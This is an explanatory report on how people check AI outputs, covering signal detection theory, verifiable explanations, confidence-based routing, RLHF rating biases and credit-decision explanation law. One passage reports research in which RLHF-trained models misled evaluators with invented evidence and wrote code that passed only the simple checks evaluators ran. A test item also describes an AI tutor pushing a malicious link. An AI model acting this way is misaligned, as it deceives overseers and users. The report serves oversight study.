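### Checking a legal summary fact by fact

A lawyer checking a summary of a deposition, the sworn testimony a witness gives before a trial, has to notice what the summary leaves out. A transcript often runs to hundreds of pages, and one omitted answer may change how the lawyer assesses the case. *Supporting Humans in Evaluating AI Summaries of Legal Depositions* (Farzi, Dietz and Lewis, 2026) presents a prototype that breaks this check into many small comparisons.

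A language model first extracts self-contained facts, which the researchers call nuggets, from the transcript. Each comes with the page and line numbers of the testimony that supports it. A model then compares the summary with these facts and scores each one as fully present (2), partially present (1) or missing (0). For partial matches, it also identifies what the summary leaves out. The lawyer sees the missing facts and decides which to add. She can click on a citation to jump to the testimony, and she makes all the edits herself.

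The prototype also rates the citations in the summary for accuracy, coverage and sufficiency. In one example, the summary states that a life insurance policy was worth $10 million. The cited testimony supports the amount but does not mention life insurance, so the prototype marks the citation as accurate and covered but insufficient. A hurried lawyer might take two favourable labels out of three as approval, although the cited passage does not support part of the claim.

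A second screen helps a lawyer choose between two summaries of the same deposition. It uses colours to distinguish facts that appear in both from facts that appear in only one, and it lists facts from the transcript that both omit.

The list of missing facts is the most useful part of the design because it makes omissions easier to check. The lawyer can decide whether the fact on page 41 belongs in the summary without reading the whole transcript to look for gaps. However, a language model also builds the list, and if it overlooks an answer that the summary omits too, the screen will show no gap. A lawyer who works through every item without opening the transcript has only compared one AI output with another. She could reduce this risk by reading a few passages of the transcript herself and checking whether the list contains their important facts.

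Farzi and colleagues set up the prototype with nine public transcripts from civil cases, averaging about 3,760 lines each. They did not test it with lawyers and report no figures on how many errors or omissions it finds. Their paper shows that such a tool can be built, but not that it helps people check better. They cite an earlier study in which highlighting the source text in legal summaries increased experts' trust and reduced their editing time, but neither result shows that the experts left fewer errors. The interface that Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues tested is a reason for caution, because it made checking faster but not meaningfully more accurate.

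### Checking as signal detection

To compare ways of checking, an organisation needs a measure of how well overseers find errors. Langer and colleagues propose using signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study decisions based on uncertain evidence. In oversight, the "signal" is an error in an AI output.

In this theory, every output leaves the overseer with some degree of suspicion. Wrong outputs arouse more suspicion on average, but some right ones look odd and some wrong ones look fine. She flags an output when her suspicion passes a certain level. Her hit rate, *H*, is the share of wrong outputs she flags, and her false-alarm rate, *F*, is the share of right outputs she flags.

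Two further numbers, sensitivity and the criterion, explain those rates. Sensitivity, *d′* ("d-prime"), is how well she can tell wrong outputs from right ones. It is the difference between her average suspicion of wrong outputs and her average suspicion of right ones, measured in standard deviations. If *d′* is 0, she cannot tell them apart. The criterion, *c*, is how much suspicion she needs before she flags an output, measured from the midpoint between the two averages. It is positive if she needs more suspicion than the midpoint and negative if she needs less.

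Both follow from the hit and false-alarm rates:

*d′* = z(*H*) − z(*F*)

*c* = −½ [z(*H*) + z(*F*)]

Here z converts a share into a position on the bell curve, so that 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. Suppose one doctor flags 77% of wrong drafts and 23% of right ones. These shares convert to about 0.75 and −0.75, which gives *d′* = 1.5 and *c* = 0. Her colleague flags 40% of wrong drafts and 4% of right ones. These convert to about −0.25 and −1.75, which gives *d′* = 1.5 and *c* = 1. The colleague is equally good at telling wrong drafts from right ones, but she catches about half as many errors because she demands more evidence before she objects.

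The distinction matters because *d′* and *c* respond to different remedies. Better comparisons, more time or relevant training can raise *d′*. A warning to "be careful" may only lower *c*, so that the doctor flags more drafts, both right and wrong. If she cannot open patients' files, she cannot tell a draft that is wrong because of a patient's smoking history from a right one, so her *d′* for that type of error is zero however careful she is.

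### A worked case with 1,000 outputs

Suppose an AI system produces 1,000 outputs, 50 of them wrong, and an overseer with *d′* = 1.5 checks them all. She fixes every wrong output she flags, but each time she flags a correct one, there is a 50% chance that she makes it wrong. These numbers are invented, and the table shows the results they would give on average.

| Overseer | Outputs flagged | Errors missed | Errors introduced | Errors remaining |
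|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 50 | 0 | 50 |
| *c* = 0 | 254 | 11.3 | 107.6 | 119 |
| *c* = 1 | 58 | 29.9 | 19.0 | 49 |
| *c* = 1.5 | 23 | 38.7 | 5.8 | 44.5 |

With *c* = 0, the overseer judges 77% of the outputs correctly and finds most of the errors, but she leaves more than twice as many errors as there were at the start. Right outputs outnumber wrong ones by 19 to 1, so even a modest false-alarm rate gives her many chances to spoil a right one. If her criterion is below about 0.96, the organisation would have fewer errors without her.

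The best criterion is about 1.5. At that setting the overseer misses 39 of the 50 errors, but she is doing as well as anyone with her sensitivity can under these assumptions. A manager who looked only at her hit rate would probably conclude that she was failing. If the manager pressed her to catch more errors, she could do so only by lowering her criterion, and the total would rise.

Other changes would improve the result more. If better evidence raised her *d′* to 2.5, about 26 errors would remain at the best criterion for that sensitivity. If *d′* stayed at 1.5 but she spoiled only 10% of the correct outputs she flagged, perhaps because a colleague reviewed her changes, about 30 would remain.

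A more accurate AI system also changes the overseer's task. If only 10 of the 1,000 outputs were wrong, the best criterion would rise to about 2.6, and she would catch roughly 3% of the errors. Even if she was modestly useful with the old system, she would contribute almost nothing with the new one without better evidence.

The model simplifies by assuming that suspicion follows two bell curves of equal spread and that the overseer never changes her criterion. It also assumes that she is equally sensitive to all errors, although a misplaced decimal point is easier to spot than a missing nodule. The exact totals matter less than the finding that an overseer can do harm even when most of her judgements are correct.

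### Where the best criterion comes from

The best criterion for flagging an output depends on how common errors are, how well the overseer can detect them and how much harm each type of mistake does. Let *M* be the harm from passing a wrong output, and *K* the average harm from flagging a right one. The overseer should flag an output when the chance that it is wrong, multiplied by *M*, exceeds the chance that it is right, multiplied by *K*. The best criterion is the point where the two products are equal.

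Before she looks at an output, the odds that it is wrong are 50 to 950. Her suspicion then changes those odds. On the bell-curve assumption, a level of suspicion *x* above the midpoint is e^(*d′x*) times as likely to come from a wrong output as from a right one, so the odds grow by that factor. Setting the two products equal at *x* = *c* gives:

e^(*d′c*) = (right outputs ÷ wrong outputs) × (*K* ÷ *M*)

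Taking the natural logarithm of both sides and dividing by *d′* gives the best criterion:

*c* = ln[(right outputs ÷ wrong outputs) × (*K* ÷ *M*)] ÷ *d′*

In the worked case, passing a wrong output leaves one error, so *M* = 1. Flagging a right output creates half an error on average, so *K* = 0.5. The bracketed term is 19 × 0.5 = 9.5, its logarithm is about 2.25, and dividing by 1.5 gives a criterion of about 1.5. *Affective Bias Through the Lens of Signal Detection Theory*, a psychology paper, gives a general form of this formula that allows any values for the four possible outcomes.

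The calculation so far treats all errors as equally bad, but they seldom are. If passing a wrong draft does ten times as much harm as spoiling a right one, for example because a missed cancer is worse than an unnecessary scan, then *M* = 10, the bracket falls to 0.95 and the best criterion is almost exactly zero. With each spoiled draft counted as one unit of harm, the total harm is 500 with no overseer, about 393 with *c* = 1.5 and about 221 with *c* = 0. The overseer who more than doubled the number of errors is now close to the best possible one, even though she behaves as before.

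An organisation therefore cannot tell whether an overseer is too strict or too lenient until it has decided how bad each of the two mistakes is. If the task specification is only "flag any errors", the overseer has to decide this herself. Gaube and colleagues note that the perceived downsides of errors and interventions influence how overseers interpret what they see. *Decision making from economic and signal detection perspectives* describes a similar choice, in which someone looks out of the window each morning and decides whether to cycle or drive. Such people estimate the quantities involved for themselves, not necessarily consciously. A commuter can reasonably do this because she is the one who gets wet if it rains. When a doctor does it, much of the harm from a mistake falls on the patient, and two doctors in the same department may be applying different values without knowing it.

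In a conference abstract on diagnostic thresholds, Herzog (2016) argues that health-care decision-makers are often unable or reluctant to state the ratio of benefits to harms that their decisions imply, or are unaware of it. He uses signal detection theory to work backwards from decisions to that ratio. A hospital that knew a doctor's criterion, her sensitivity and the error rate could do the same with the formula above, then ask whether patients would accept the ratio her decisions imply. Getting those figures requires testing with outputs whose correctness somebody has established independently.

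A criterion can also shift without anyone deciding to change it. Benk and Miller (2026), in *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, asked 290 people to judge whether sets of 16 words contained a particular theme. Some worked without AI, some saw a recommendation from an AI system that was right 70% of the time, with or without extra information, and some could explore the evidence but got no recommendation. Neither accuracy nor sensitivity differed significantly between the groups. But people who saw recommendations needed less evidence to decide that the theme was present, with criteria 0.19 to 0.34 lower than those of people working without AI. The group that explored the evidence without a recommendation showed no significant shift, but averaged 48.5 seconds per decision, compared with 28.9 seconds for those who saw only a recommendation.

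This experiment shows that an organisation could change its screens, find that accuracy was the same and not notice that people were making a different mix of mistakes. In the worked case, lowering *c* from 1 to 0.7 would raise the number of remaining errors from 49 to about 59. The result does not show that recommendations make overseers flag more or fewer wrong outputs, because the "signal" was a theme, not an AI error. Benk and Miller also conclude that experts are just as susceptible as novices, because participants who knew more about the task had higher sensitivity but similar criteria. The data do not support that conclusion, since the participants were members of the public solving word puzzles.

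Even a rough statement of how bad each kind of mistake is can be useful. A hospital might write that passing a wrong CT draft is about ten times as bad as spoiling a right one. With the numbers in the worked case, the doctor should then flag about a quarter of all drafts, most of them correct. The hospital would have to give her time to investigate those drafts, or admit that it wants a different balance between the two mistakes.

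## How the AI's explanations and style affect the person checking

When a doctor investigates a doubtful AI-drafted CT report, the system often provides more than the draft, such as a highlighted part of the scan, a confidence level or a paragraph of reasons. This material helps her tell right drafts from wrong ones more reliably if it gives her something to compare the draft with. If it only makes the draft more persuasive, she will approve more drafts, both right and wrong.

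### When an explanation makes checking cheaper

*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) argues that an AI's explanation improves a decision only to the extent that it helps the person verify the AI's answer. The paper's measure of success is complementary performance, meaning that the person and the AI together do better than either would alone.

The main example is a maze. An AI system reports that there is a way through, and without an explanation a person has to solve the maze herself or take the answer on trust. If the system draws the route, she can check whether it crosses a wall, which is faster than searching for a route herself. This check can confirm that there is a way through but can't rule it out, because a drawn route that hits a wall does not prove that no other route exists.

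A small change to the question can remove the benefit. Suppose the maze has three exits and the system recommends one as the nearest. A person shown a route to that exit learns little about the other two, so she still has most of the checking to do. Fok and Weld expect that she would need to see the shortest route to each exit, but they did not test this.

The same kind of explanation can therefore be useful for one task and useless for another. A highlighted sentence in a trusted encyclopedia is enough to confirm that Einstein was born in Ulm. Highlighted praise in a film review doesn't establish that the review is favourable, because the reviewer may love the special effects and still think the film was terrible. In the CT draft, a mark on the scan helps the doctor check that the nodule exists, but a note that the system based "no follow-up" on the nodule's size and smooth edge doesn't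 help her discover that the patient smoked for thirty years.

Like Zhu and colleagues, Fok and Weld think that an explanation can help someone judge a single answer without describing how the system reached it. For example, a person in a maze can check a drawn route without knowing how the system found it. They think such a description matters more to people who debug or audit a system.

Fok and Weld sorted 29 tasks from earlier experiments by whether the AI's explanation let people verify its answer. In 24 tasks it did not, and Fok and Weld could not credit the explanation in any of these with complementary performance, where a person and an AI together do better than either alone. In the other five, which included trivia questions and mazes, the explanation did allow verification, and the teams achieved complementary performance.

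The pattern is striking, but Fok and Weld themselves decided which explanations allowed verification, and they already knew the results when they did. They also treat verifiability as a matter of degree, which is realistic but makes the theory harder to refute, since a defender can always say that an explanation that helped must have made checking a little easier.

An explanation can expose an error without helping anyone find the right answer. If a system diagnoses lung cancer and highlights a mark outside the lung, the doctor has good reason to distrust the diagnosis, even though she hasn't established whether the patient has cancer. Some experiments found complementary performance when explanations revealed mistakes this blatant. Fok and Weld concede such cases but reply that they are rare. A system can give a credible reason for a wrong answer, or a bad reason for a right one, in which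 case the doctor has to make the diagnosis from scratch and saves no time. Their reply explains why explanations seldom help in this way, but these cases are still the best evidence that Fok and Weld go too far in claiming that explanations help only when they let a person verify the answer.

### Dividing the work by the AI's confidence

When an answer takes a lot of work to check, a person can still decide whether to accept it by judging whether she or the AI system is more likely to be right. Fok and Weld would judge her reliance by the quality of that strategy. This report defines over-reliance as accepting a wrong output, and they object that this can make a sensible choice look careless. Suppose she has been right 60% of the time on a task and the system 99.999% of the time. If she is unsure and accepts its answer, she has chosen well even if the answer turns out to be wrong. An organisation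 can still count accepted errors to see how many got through, but a single one does not show that the overseer did her job badly.

An organisation can build this kind of strategy into its workflow by sending people only the outputs on which they are likely to do better than the AI. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind tested whether the AI's own confidence could identify those outputs.

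The researchers used 1,918 sentences from answers that Google's Gemini chatbot gave real users in late 2023 and early 2024. Three specially trained raters judged whether each sentence was accurate, and their majority verdict served as the ground truth. The AI fact-checker was a version of Gemini 1.5 Pro. It split each sentence into separate claims, searched the web, selected quotations, reasoned about each claim and labelled the sentence accurate or inaccurate. The researchers ran it 50 times on every sentence and discarded runs with formatting faults. The most common label among the remaining runs became the fact-checker's answer, and the share of those runs that gave this label became its confidence.

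Jain and colleagues also recruited 475 people online to check the sentences without AI help. Individually, these raters were right 75.1% of the time, and their majority vote was right 80.6% of the time. The AI was right 87.7% of the time. But on the 280 sentences where its confidence was 62% or lower, the AI was right only 60.5% of the time, compared with 71.3% for the human majority. Using the human majority's verdict for those sentences and the AI's for the rest raised overall accuracy to 89.3%.

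That gain amounts to about 30 sentences out of 1,918. It is probably overstated, because the researchers chose the 62% cut-off on the same sentences they used to measure the gain. A range of other cut-offs also beat the AI alone, so the result does not depend on choosing exactly 62%. The method needs a confidence score that falls when the system is likely to be wrong, and people whose accuracy does not fall as steeply on the same sentences.

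### Evidence without a verdict

Jain and colleagues next tested whether the AI could help people judge the sentences it was least sure about, even though it was worse at judging them than people were. They compared ten groups averaging 72 people each. One group worked without help, and eight saw different parts of the fact-checker's output. The last saw a "debate" consisting of two AI-written arguments, one that the sentence was accurate and one that it was not.

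The table shows the average accuracy of individual raters in eight of the groups on the 280 low-confidence sentences. "Higher" and "lower" mean a statistically significant difference from the group without help.

| What raters saw | All 280 sentences | Where the AI was right | Where the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI help | 67.3% | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| Search results | 68.7% | No clear change | No clear change |
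| Search results and selected evidence | 73.3% | 79.3% | 64.0% |
| AI's label | No clear change | Higher | No clear change |
| AI's label and confidence | No clear change | Higher | Lower |
| Evidence, reasoning and label | 69.8% | 86% | Lower, about 45% (calculated from the other figures) |
| Evidence, reasoning, label and confidence | No clear change | 84% | Lower |
| Debate | 64.9% | No clear change | No clear change |

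Only the raters who saw search results and selected evidence did significantly better overall than unaided raters. Those who also saw the AI's reasoning and label did best when the AI was right, but they did so much worse than unaided raters when it was wrong that most of the benefit disappeared. Raters who saw only the evidence were given quotations without a verdict they could adopt. They did better than unaided raters when the AI was right and no worse when it was wrong.

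Carelessness does not fully explain the over-reliance. Raters saw warnings in several places on the screen that the AI's output could be misleading. In a further test, the researchers offered raters a bonus equal to their hourly pay if at least 80% of their ratings were correct. Those who saw the AI's evidence, reasoning and label still did significantly worse than unaided raters on the sentences the AI had got wrong.

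These results fit Fok and Weld's argument, but every form of AI help slowed raters down, and quoted evidence slowed them more than most other forms did. The quotations may have made further checking worthwhile, for example by leading people to the original web pages. An organisation that wants better checking shouldn't assume that the same display will also make checking faster.

The AI's help can still bias a rater after its verdict is removed. The AI chose the search terms and the quotations, and a rater who relies only on these may never see a source that contradicts the quotations.

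Raters who saw the evidence also contributed to the study's best overall result. The researchers collected several ratings per sentence from 264 people and took a majority vote, which was right on 84.5% of the low-confidence sentences. Combining these verdicts with the AI's raised overall accuracy to 91.3%. But this round was open to people who had taken part before, so practice may explain some of the improvement.

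A later round strengthens that suspicion. The raters had more experience by then, and those without AI help were right on 74.1% of the low-confidence sentences, up from 67.3%. Showing raters evidence no longer improved accuracy significantly. The AI and raters combined reached 90.3% accuracy when the raters had no help and 90.5% when they saw evidence. Showing raters the AI's full output with its confidence score reduced their accuracy on the low-confidence sentences from 74.1% to 70.0%. A hospital that tested a display on new staff could find a year later that it no longer helped them, or had started to do harm.

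### When the AI is confidently wrong

Fact-checking single sentences suits this approach because much of the evidence is on the web. Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, tried similar methods on harder and more varied questions. They assembled 1,886 items on factual knowledge, science, reasoning, long stories and detecting deception. The AI was OpenAI's GPT-5-mini, and more than 420 members of the public answered the questions. The researchers excluded one set of factual questions because the AI got nearly all of them right, and reported results on 952 test items from the rest.

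The AI was right on 68.9% of those items, and a majority vote of the human participants was right on 49.9%. Dividing the items by confidence raised the combined accuracy to only 69.3%, and the study was far too small to distinguish that gain from chance.

On 85 of the 952 items, the people were right and the AI was wrong, so a perfect way of choosing between them would have scored higher, at 77.8%. But the method sent only nine of those 85 items to people, because the AI was fairly confident about most of the others. On the deception items, the AI's confidence was no better than chance at separating its right answers from its wrong ones.

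Adjusting the scores would not solve this. If a system is right 80% of the time and reports 80% confidence on every item, its scores are accurate on average, but nobody can use them to decide which items a person should check. In the hospital, a drafting system that never sees patients' files will report the same confidence for the former smoker as for a patient who never smoked. If the doctor receives only low-confidence drafts, she may never see the one that is wrong because the patient used to smoke.

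Xu and colleagues also suggest sorting by the type of question. In one set of factual questions, all 12 items that people got right and the AI got wrong were simple lookups, whereas the AI did better on questions that required several linked facts. In one set of suspicious conversations, people noticed social manipulation, while the AI noticed technical threats such as disguised links. These observations come from small numbers of items that the researchers examined afterwards, so any sorting rule based on them would still need testing.

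The study also tested two kinds of help on the 122 test items where the AI was least confident. In "top-2 assistance", people saw the AI's two most likely answers, each with a short explanation. Where the AI's own answer was right, human accuracy rose from 43.5% to 60.9%. Where it was wrong, accuracy rose from 19.3% to 24.6%, but this increase was not statistically significant.

Xu and colleagues interpret the pattern as over-reliance. Participants adopted an AI suggestion 77% of the time when the AI was right and 61% of the time when it was wrong. The evidence of harm is weaker than in the fact-checking study, though, because people who saw the two answers did no worse on the AI's errors than people without help. The uncertainty ranges for the two gains also overlap. Top-2 assistance clearly helped people recognise right answers, but there is little sign that it helped them catch wrong ones.

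The researchers' reading of individual items supports Fok and Weld. Suggestions helped most when they made checking easier, for instance by giving people a specific idea to look for in a long story. They did harm when the task was tedious and a wrong suggestion gave people a way to avoid careful reasoning.

### What delegating subtasks changed

The other kind of help Xu and colleagues tested was subtask delegation. GPT-5-mini broke each question into about nine smaller ones on average, answered them and gave its confidence in each answer. People had to answer the smaller questions where its confidence was below 80%, about a fifth of the total. GPT-5-mini then combined all the answers into a final one.

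The paper's detailed results do not support its introduction's claim that this improved accuracy on the low-confidence items. Average accuracy was 26.3%, slightly below the 28.4% that people achieved without help. By majority vote, delegation raised accuracy from 45% to 55% on 20 factual questions that required several separate lookups. It also raised accuracy on questions about long stories from 37.5% to 62.5%, but people had received almost none of the subtasks, and the AI alone also achieved 62.5%.

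Delegation gave the wrong answer on every deception item. In one conversation, an AI gardening tutor tried to get the user to click a malicious link. GPT-5-mini divided the conversation into ten subtasks on topics such as weeds, ground cover and keeping cats away. None covered whether the tutor was behaving suspiciously, so the people answering the subtasks weren't prompted to say that it was.

Delegation also let the AI decide which claims needed checking. A person could answer every question it gave her correctly and never be given the one that mattered. A hospital would face the same risk if its software prompted the doctor to confirm the nodule's size, shape and position but never to check for a second nodule.

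Delegation did not produce the same difference between the AI's right and wrong answers as top-2 assistance did. Xu and colleagues attribute this to people working on subtasks without seeing the AI's answers, but they describe a method in which participants do see its proposed answers. The result is therefore weak evidence that hiding answers prevents over-reliance.

### "Which answer is better?"

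The people in these experiments checked finished outputs. Developers also ask people to judge outputs during training, and those judgements affect what later overseers see. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), raters typically compare two answers to the same request and choose the better one. A separate model learns to predict their choices, and developers then train the language model to give answers that the predictor scores highly.

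Asking a rater which answer is better combines several questions. She may prefer a clear answer with a wrong date to a clumsy one with the right date. Her choice doesn't show whether she noticed the wrong date and accepted it or never checked it.

Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, measured how well a single overall score reflects specific errors in AI outputs. One group of raters marked 900 outputs for ten kinds of error, such as factual mistakes, repetition and refusal to answer. Another group gave the same outputs an overall score from 1 to 5. Refusals lowered the overall score most, and much more than factual errors or statements that misrepresented the material in the request did.

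The researchers then instructed several language models to answer either cautiously or assertively. They carefully checked a sample of the answers themselves and compared the results with ordinary raters' ratings. The raters missed factual errors in general, and missed more in assertive answers. They also thought the cautious answers contained more factual errors than answers in the models' normal style, whereas the researchers found fewer. The cautious answers tended to be shorter, so they made fewer claims that could be wrong. Hosking and colleagues admit that their own checks were not strictly unbiased, since they knew what they were testing.

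If raters reward confidence, training can teach a model to sound confident. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) examined whether such training can also make wrong answers harder to catch. They compared small language models before and after the training on answering questions about long passages and writing computer programs. Thirty-five experienced readers had three minutes to judge each answer about a passage, and ten students with programming experience had ten minutes to judge each program.

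Training the models increased the share of outputs that people approved by 6.0 to 14.3 percentage points, depending on the task and the reward, but barely increased the share that were correct. In one version of the reading task, evaluators accepted 41.0% of wrong answers before the training and 65.1% afterwards. The trained models defended wrong answers with cherry-picked or invented evidence and with consistent but untrue arguments.

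The programming task shows how this can happen unintentionally. Evaluators tended to check a program by running two or three simple tests, so the researchers imitated them by rewarding the model whenever its program passed the two simplest tests available. The model learned to write programs that passed the tests evaluators were likely to try but failed on harder cases. The programs were also less readable, which made their faults harder to find by inspection.

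The measurements from these experiments are now mainly of historical interest, because the models were small, the evaluators had little time, and the programming reward was a deliberately crude copy of human checking. More recent work supports the account of how people respond. Participants in Xu and colleagues' study often adopted wrong suggestions from a much more capable model, and Chanda and colleagues saw the same in some physicians. Neither study compared a model before and after training on approval, so they can't show how much of a current system's persuasiveness comes from that training.

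### Rating accuracy and presentation separately

An obvious remedy is to have a rater judge whether the answer is accurate, and then have the same rater or another judge separately whether it is clear, well organised and suited to its reader. Developers can then see whether a new version's answers are more accurate or only more pleasant to read.

Separate ratings for accuracy and presentation help less if developers add them together. Suppose a polished but wrong answer gets 4 out of 10 for accuracy and 10 for presentation, while a plain but correct one gets 9 and 4. The wrong answer scores higher, 14 to 13. If developers require at least 8 for accuracy before they count presentation, the correct answer ranks first. The appropriate threshold depends on the use, since a mistake matters more in a radiology report than in a party invitation.

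Even when raters score each quality of an answer separately, their judgement of one can affect their judgement of another. Hosking and colleagues sometimes showed raters an answer that a model had written for a different request. Such an answer is irrelevant, but it is no more likely to contain factual errors or contradict itself. Raters still marked it down for both, perhaps because a poor first impression influenced their other ratings. Marking factual errors as a separate category also did not stop raters from missing more of them in assertive answers.

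Hosking and colleagues think that precise instructions, several examples and trained raters could partly reduce the problem. The fact-checking study suggests going further by giving the accuracy rater a smaller task and something to compare the answer with. Jain and colleagues' raters judged one sentence at a time and could search the web. They weren't asked whether they liked the answer, so they had no reason to reward its layout or friendly tone. Other raters could judge the presentation without knowing the accuracy score, so that neither judgement affects the other.

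This takes more work than asking for a quick preference. Checking individual facts is slow, and raters disagree about factual errors more than about obvious faults such as refusals. The accuracy rater also needs a separate question about omissions, because a sentence-by-sentence check misses them.

### Training for checkable answers

Developers can also train a system to produce answers that people can check. Jain and colleagues did this by training a fact-checker on example answers written by people, who had to split a sentence into claims, search for evidence and cite it. Software rejected an answer if a claim had no citation, a listed piece of evidence was never cited, or a quotation did not match the search results word for word. The researchers applied a similar format check to the AI's output.

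These rules prevent invented quotations and give readers a place to start, but they still have to judge whether a quotation supports the claim. The fact-checker could also produce well-formatted reasoning for a wrong label.

Rewarding answers that merely look easy to check would therefore repeat the mistake in the programming experiment. If raters give higher marks for citations but seldom open them, a model can get those marks with citations that don't support its claims. A better test would give raters a mix of answers already known to be right or wrong, and measure how well raters can tell which are which. Developers would then reward a style that makes errors easier to find, even if raters approve fewer answers.

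The supplier of the CT drafting tool would face this choice if it used doctors' approvals to improve its product. A doctor might click "approve" after comparing the draft with the scan and the patient's file, or just because the draft read well at the end of a long shift. Training on those clicks would reward both drafts equally. The supplier would learn more from a smaller set of drafts on which doctors had recorded what they compared, what they found wrong and, separately, what they thought of the wording.

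## Explaining a decision that an AI helped to make

A record that somebody clicked "approve" is of little use when the affected person asks for reasons. In a second invented case, a woman applies to a bank for an €8,000 car loan. The bank has bought an AI system that scores applications from 0 to 100, and its policy is to refuse those below 60. She scores 54, mainly because her credit file goes back only 14 months. A loan officer sees the score and her application form, but not what lowered the score. He notices that her income is modest, thinks 54 looks plausible and confirms the refusal. When she rings to ask why, he tells her her income was too low.

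He may well believe this, but the bank can test it by running the system again with changed data. Suppose 20% more income would have raised her score to 56, which is still a refusal, while a five-year credit history would have raised it to 68. Then her income did not make the difference. She may now take on extra shifts and reapply, only to be refused again. She also has no reason to check her credit file, where she might have found that six years of repaid loans under her previous name were missing.

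### Three accounts of one refusal

The bank could answer her question with three different accounts.

| Account | In the loan case | Who can truthfully give it |
|---|---|---|
| General account: how the system works | It scores people on income, debts and credit history, and is wrong at a known rate | The supplier, and bank staff who have tested the system |
| Output account: why it gave this score | A short credit history pulled her down to 54 | Someone who can examine the system or rerun it on her data |
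| Decision account: why the bank acted on the score | The bank refuses scores below 60, and the officer made no exception | The officer, together with whoever set the policy |

The output account is often the hardest to get. If the system were a simple scorecard that added up points, anyone with the card and her data could see what lowered the total. Many advanced systems don't allow this. In *Accuracy is not all you need! The Reasons to Require AI Explainability*, Buijsman (2026) explains that people can access the calculations inside a neural network, but there are too many to survey and single ones are hard to interpret. Rerunning the system with a longer history can show that the score would have been higher, but not why the system gives history so much weight.

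The account of the decision depends on what the officer did. If he had assessed the application himself and would have refused it even with a score of 70, low income could be the bank's true reason. But he only checked whether a score of 54 looked plausible, and he would have approved the loan at 70.

### Why checking the score does not supply the reason

A more thorough check would not necessarily have helped him explain the score. Suppose he works out the applicant's monthly budget before looking at the score and finds that she cannot afford the repayments. His conclusion agrees with the system's, which is some evidence that refusing her is right, but he still doesn't know why she scored 54. If he tells her that the system marked her down for low income, he is presenting his own reason as the system's.

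Tracing the score back to its inputs would bring him closer to an explanation, because he would see the 14-month history. But he would also see her income, debts and address, and the list wouldn't show which inputs mattered. Checking the score against the bank's rule would show only that her score of 54 is below the threshold of 60.

An explanation of a wrong decision can also be true. "We refused you because your file shows only 14 months of credit" accurately explains the refusal even if the file is incomplete. It would also have led the applicant to notice the missing loans.

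### What the law requires people to explain

A similar refusal led to an important ruling on explanations by the EU's Court of Justice (CJEU), *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025). A mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract costing €10 a month because an automated assessment by the credit firm Dun & Bradstreet rated her not creditworthy. When she asked for the logic behind this, the firm told her that it had weighted certain facts about her equally. According to the Viennese court that referred the case, the score the firm disclosed suggested that her credit was very good.

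Article 15(1)(h) of the GDPR gives people a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in automated decisions about them. The CJEU held that this includes a right to an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to their data. The company must make the explanation concise and intelligible. A mathematical formula or a description of every step is not enough, because most people could not use it. The company cannot refuse on the grounds that its system is too complex to explain. If it claims that an explanation would reveal a trade secret, it must show the information to a regulator or court, which decides how much the person may see.

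The judges suggested that one way to explain a credit profile might be to tell the person how far different data would have changed the result. The bank in the loan case could tell the applicant that a five-year history would have brought her score to 68. It would have to choose its examples carefully, though. Doubling her income might also have raised her score to just over 60, and if the bank mentioned only this, its explanation would be true but would hide the more important cause.

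The ruling concerns decisions based solely on automated processing, so the bank might reply that its officer made this decision. That reply is weak if officers nearly always follow the score. *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects*, a note by the law firm Arthur Cox, points out that the Court's earlier SCHUFA ruling treats automated scoring as a decision in itself when a third party "draws strongly" on the score. SCHUFA supplied its scores to other companies, so the ruling does not settle whether the same applies when a bank runs its own system. If the officer did make up his own mind, the applicant's right to an explanation under Article 15(1)(h) is less certain, but she still needs his reasons.

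Article 86 of the *EU AI Act* covers decisions that an organisation takes on the basis of an AI output, whether or not a person was involved, so a bank could not avoid it simply by adding a loan officer. It applies to most of the high-risk uses in the Act's Annex III, which include assessing creditworthiness. If a decision has legal or similarly significant effects that a person considers harmful to her health, safety or fundamental rights, she can ask the deployer what part the system played in the procedure and what "the main elements of the decision taken" were. This comes closer than Article 15(1)(h) to requiring the decision account. Kowalski (2026) reports in *AI Act*, a law firm's overview, that under the Commission's draft guidelines, human involvement does not affect whether a system is high-risk. Article 86 would not help the woman with the lung nodule if the drafting tool is high-risk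 only because it is a medical device, since those systems fall under Annex I.

It is less clear when people can start to use this right. *Article 86*, an annotated copy of the provision from before the Digital Omnibus, gives 2 August 2026 as the starting date. The European Union's amending law postponed Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III, which do not contain Article 86, and left that date unchanged. The Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* confirms that the Act became generally applicable on 2 August, so on its face Article 86 already applies.

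However, the rules that classify systems as high-risk are in the postponed sections, which apply to credit scoring only from 2 December 2027. The Act also exempts high-risk systems that were on the market before the relevant date unless their design later changes significantly, although systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030. A bank can therefore argue that it owes no explanation under Article 86 yet, and may never owe one for an older system it leaves unchanged. An applicant can reply that Annex III already names credit scoring and that lawmakers could have postponed Article 86 but did not. The amending law does not resolve this disagreement.

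US lending law requires reasons more directly. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and its implementing rule, Regulation B, a lender that refuses credit must send the applicant an adverse-action notice. The notice must give the specific main reasons or tell her that she can ask for them. The lender cannot say only that she failed to reach a qualifying score. Under the regulation's official commentary, the reasons must be factors that the lender actually considered or scored. A US bank that refused the applicant because her credit history lowered her score would therefore have to name that history, not her income. It would not have to explain how or why the history counted against her. These duties apply whether a person or a machine made the decision.

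### Spreading the work across an organisation

The loan officer could not have given all three accounts by himself, and the UK's data-protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), does not expect him to. The ICO's *Organisational roles and functions for explaining AI* divides the work among several roles. A product manager decides what kinds of explanation the system must support. The development team builds and tests the system, preferably with methods that people can interpret, and extracts explanations from it. The "implementer", here the loan officer, weighs that information with other evidence and decides what to do. Compliance staff check that the organisation explains its decisions and may deal with complaints. Senior managers have overall responsibility. In a small organisation, one person may fill several of these roles.

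A bank that buys its system from a supplier is still primarily responsible for making sure that the system can produce an explanation. The bank should get enough training from the supplier for its officers to understand the system, and it may need a second model to help explain the first. The ICO is reviewing this guidance because of the Data (Use and Access) Act, so the details may change.

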